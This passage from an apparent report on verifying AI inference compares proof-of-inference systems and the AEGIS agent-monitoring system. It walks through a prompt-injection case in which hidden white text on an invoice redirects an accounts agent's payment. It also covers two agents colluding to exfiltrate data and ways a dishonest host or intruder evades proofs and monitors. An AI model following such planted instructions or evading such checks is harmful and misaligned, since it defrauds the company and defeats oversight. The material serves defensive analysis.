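| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Proving time | Under 15 minutes per inference | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The proof size and checking time for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured a 7-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues give 803 seconds as the checking time for the 13-billion-parameter model, but this is probably the proving time, so their estimate of 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply is probably far too high.

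FlashProve's nine seconds per request is an average over a batch of 24, which takes nearly four minutes to prove. Anthropic measured 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own integer model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that running Llama-3-8B in a GPU's TEE cut throughput by only 3% under load. The extra computation would give the company a proof that does not depend on the chip maker.

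*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a faster protocol, which takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the intermediate values and 12 milliseconds to check a 3.4 MB proof. The protocol opens only the values along a path through the network, so one check is weaker evidence than a proof of the whole computation.

Current proofs cover less than one might expect from their names. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The accounts agent's instructions, tool definitions and invoice could easily exceed that limit. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, it checks only one token of the reply by default and accepts a shortened reply as complete. If the model wrote "Account 9902 is approved after a phone check", a host could cut the sentence after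 "approved". Sable proves every token and the point at which the reply ended.

Sable also derives its random choices from a number supplied by the client, so the host cannot generate 20 answers to the same prompt and pick its favourite, as the contractor with the attested guardrail could. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

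Most services still use floating-point models, whose replies these systems can't prove exactly. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. FlashProve can apply a looser test to such replies, but this has the same drawback as the forgiving auditor's tolerance. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a project independent of FlashProve, aims to prove ordinary floating-point replies, including random sampling. Song reports that proving took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument remains unproved.

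### What a dishonest host can still do

| Method | What the verifier needs | Against a dishonest host |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Access to a genuine copy | Weak, because the host can cheat selectively |
| Re-running | Weights, full prompt, settings and seed | Strong, apart from the tolerance for rounding |
| TOPLOC | Weights, full prompt, reply and fingerprint | Shows that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it |
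| SVIP | A trusted checking model and a secret | Fails if the host learns the secret |
| Proof of inference | Commitment to the weights, full prompt, reply and proof | Strong for whatever the proof covers |

The last row assumes that the verifying program has no serious bugs. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove FlashProve's security properties, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

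Even a perfect proof of inference leaves the accounts department exposed. In simplified form, a Sable proof establishes three things about a prompt x and a reply y:

1. C is the published commitment to the weights W.
2. y = F(W, x, r), where F is the integer model and r is the random seed.
3. y ends where the settings say it should.

Suppose x contains the company's instructions and the altered invoice with white text naming account 9902, and y is the model's request to pay that account. All three statements are true, so the verifier must accept the proof, but they would be true whether or not the invoice was genuine or the payment was right. Every prompt that the integer model can process has a reply with a valid proof, so the proof alone cannot rule out any of those prompts.

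The verifier can read x and look for the fraud only if the host reveals the whole prompt, and Song wants to let providers hide part of it. If a provider hid the system prompt, the proof could be valid even if that prompt contained an instruction to send every payment to 9902.

The proof also covers only the model's reply, not what the agent does afterwards. On a compromised host, an intruder can obtain a valid proof that the model's reply was an instruction to pay account 4417, then send the payment server an order to pay account 9902. The bank could prevent this by requiring the proof with each order and comparing the account numbers, but it would have to wait for the proof before paying.

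### Checking actions against a job

To find out whether the agent kept to its task, somebody has to compare its actions with a description of that task. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system called AEGIS to do this on the shared computers that scientists use for large calculations. They were concerned about an agent that has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions, perhaps hidden in a data file. AEGIS works like this:

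1. Before a job starts, the system creates a signed profile of what the agent may do. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and the exchange of data with other agents.
2. A monitor in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts programs.
3. Every second, a collector on the machine signs a report of these events.
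4. A central verifier compares the report with the profile, and looks for files that one agent writes and another soon reads.
5. If the agent breaks a rule, the system slows it down, removes its access to shared files, or suspends or ends the job.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks, three times each, on one 256-core server. In three of the attacks, hidden instructions reached the agent through a shared data file, a temporary folder used by several users, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected every attack in about half a second. This delay resulted from the test design, because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting period. With a ten-second period, detection took five seconds.

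By then, the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. A password can fit in 50 bytes, and about 15 international bank account numbers can fit in 519. An agent could also order a payment within half a second, so in the accounts department AEGIS would be better for limiting damage than for preventing it.

A separate series of simulated tests showed how much the results depend on particular rules:

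| Configuration | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Full system | 4 of 4 |
| Without limits on data volume | 3 of 4 |
| Without rules for sensitive files | 3 of 4 |
| Without comparison between agents | 3 of 4 |
| Without a list of known attack phrases | 3 of 4 |
| Only rules about file locations | 0 of 4 |

AEGIS leaves the list of attack phrases off by default, and would then miss one of these four simulated attacks. Three other kinds of defence (monitoring outgoing data, auditing files and running the agent in a sandbox) each detected two of the four. Li and colleagues built these comparison systems and designed the attacks themselves, so the results do not show how AEGIS would perform against an attacker who had studied its rules.

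AEGIS was also tested on six harmless jobs, including genomics analysis, model training and climate data processing, and raised no alerts over 42 actions. That is too few actions to show that false alarms are rare. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would mean seven false alarms a day for an agent that takes 100 actions a day.

The overhead appears small. The central verifier used about 0.04% of processor time when reports were sent every second. Monitoring slowed continuous file opening by 24% and continuous file reading by 28%, but ordinary jobs spend much less of their time on these operations.

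Unlike a proof of inference, AEGIS requires an honest host. Li and colleagues say the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler must all be trustworthy. An intruder who controls the kernel can hide a file access from the monitor, and the collector will then sign an incomplete report. Measured boot or a TEE could give the verifier evidence that the approved kernel and collector started, but not that they remained intact.

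### From properties of programs to conduct of agents

Attesting to something broader than a digest is an old idea. A bank that accepts only the digest h3 has to approve every new release of the harness. It could instead accept any program with a certain property, such as never sending payment data to an unlisted address. A new release with that property would then need no separate approval, but someone the bank trusts would have to establish that the program has the property.

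Li and colleagues cite several earlier systems of this kind. In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed using a virtual machine to attest to what a program does, not just which code it contains. PRIMA (2006) extended measurement to also cover how information flows between programs. Kil and colleagues argued in 2009 that attestation should cover a program while it runs. ARI (2023) checks whether machines such as robots carry out their missions correctly.

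Li and colleagues overstate how much behavioural attestation differs from earlier work when they call it "fundamentally new". AEGIS's more specific contribution is to derive the rules from an AI agent's current job and compare the actions of several agents. Most earlier work checked whether a program had a lasting property, while AEGIS checks whether an agent's actions stayed within the rules that applied at the time, which may change between morning and afternoon.

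### Who writes the rules

An AEGIS user can write a profile by hand, choose a template for a common kind of job, or let a language model infer the rules from a description of the task. The last option is convenient but adds another model that can make mistakes. If that model is given "process this month's invoices" and allows access to the whole finance folder, the agent can read the payroll without breaking any rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS's guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and recommend human review where mistakes would be serious.

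If the company writes its own profile, the bank learns only that the agent obeyed the company's rules, which may allow almost anything. The bank should therefore read the profile, or write the parts that concern payments.

AEGIS's rules also do not cover some of the accounts agent's risks, because they apply to file and network access and not to payment details. A profile might allow the agent to read the invoice folder and contact the model provider and payment server. If the agent follows an instruction in white text on an invoice and tries to open the full list of payees, AEGIS can detect a forbidden file access. If the text instead changes the account from 4417 to 9902, the agent opens the same files, contacts the same server and sends about the same amount of data as it would for a normal payment. AEGIS cannot detect the change because the account number is inside an encrypted message.

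A gateway that reads the payment order can apply more specific rules. The finance director wants the agent to pay suppliers what the company owes them, which the company might translate as follows:

- The account must match the supplier's file.
- The amount must match the purchase order.
- The agent may pay each invoice only once.

These rules would stop the payment to 9902, as well as an order for 48,000 euros or a duplicate payment. But an invoice for 40 chairs would satisfy all three rules even if the supplier had delivered only 30. The company could add a rule about delivery records, but the evidence would then depend on whoever counted the chairs. The rules can also block payments the director would want, such as one to an honest supplier that has just changed banks.

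Each new rule covers a case that somebody has thought of. Otsuka and colleagues list "semantic intent verification", checking that an agent's actions match what its principal meant, among five gaps they believe more engineering alone will not close. A signed profile can prove which rules the director approved, but the director may never have considered what the agent should do about the ten missing chairs.
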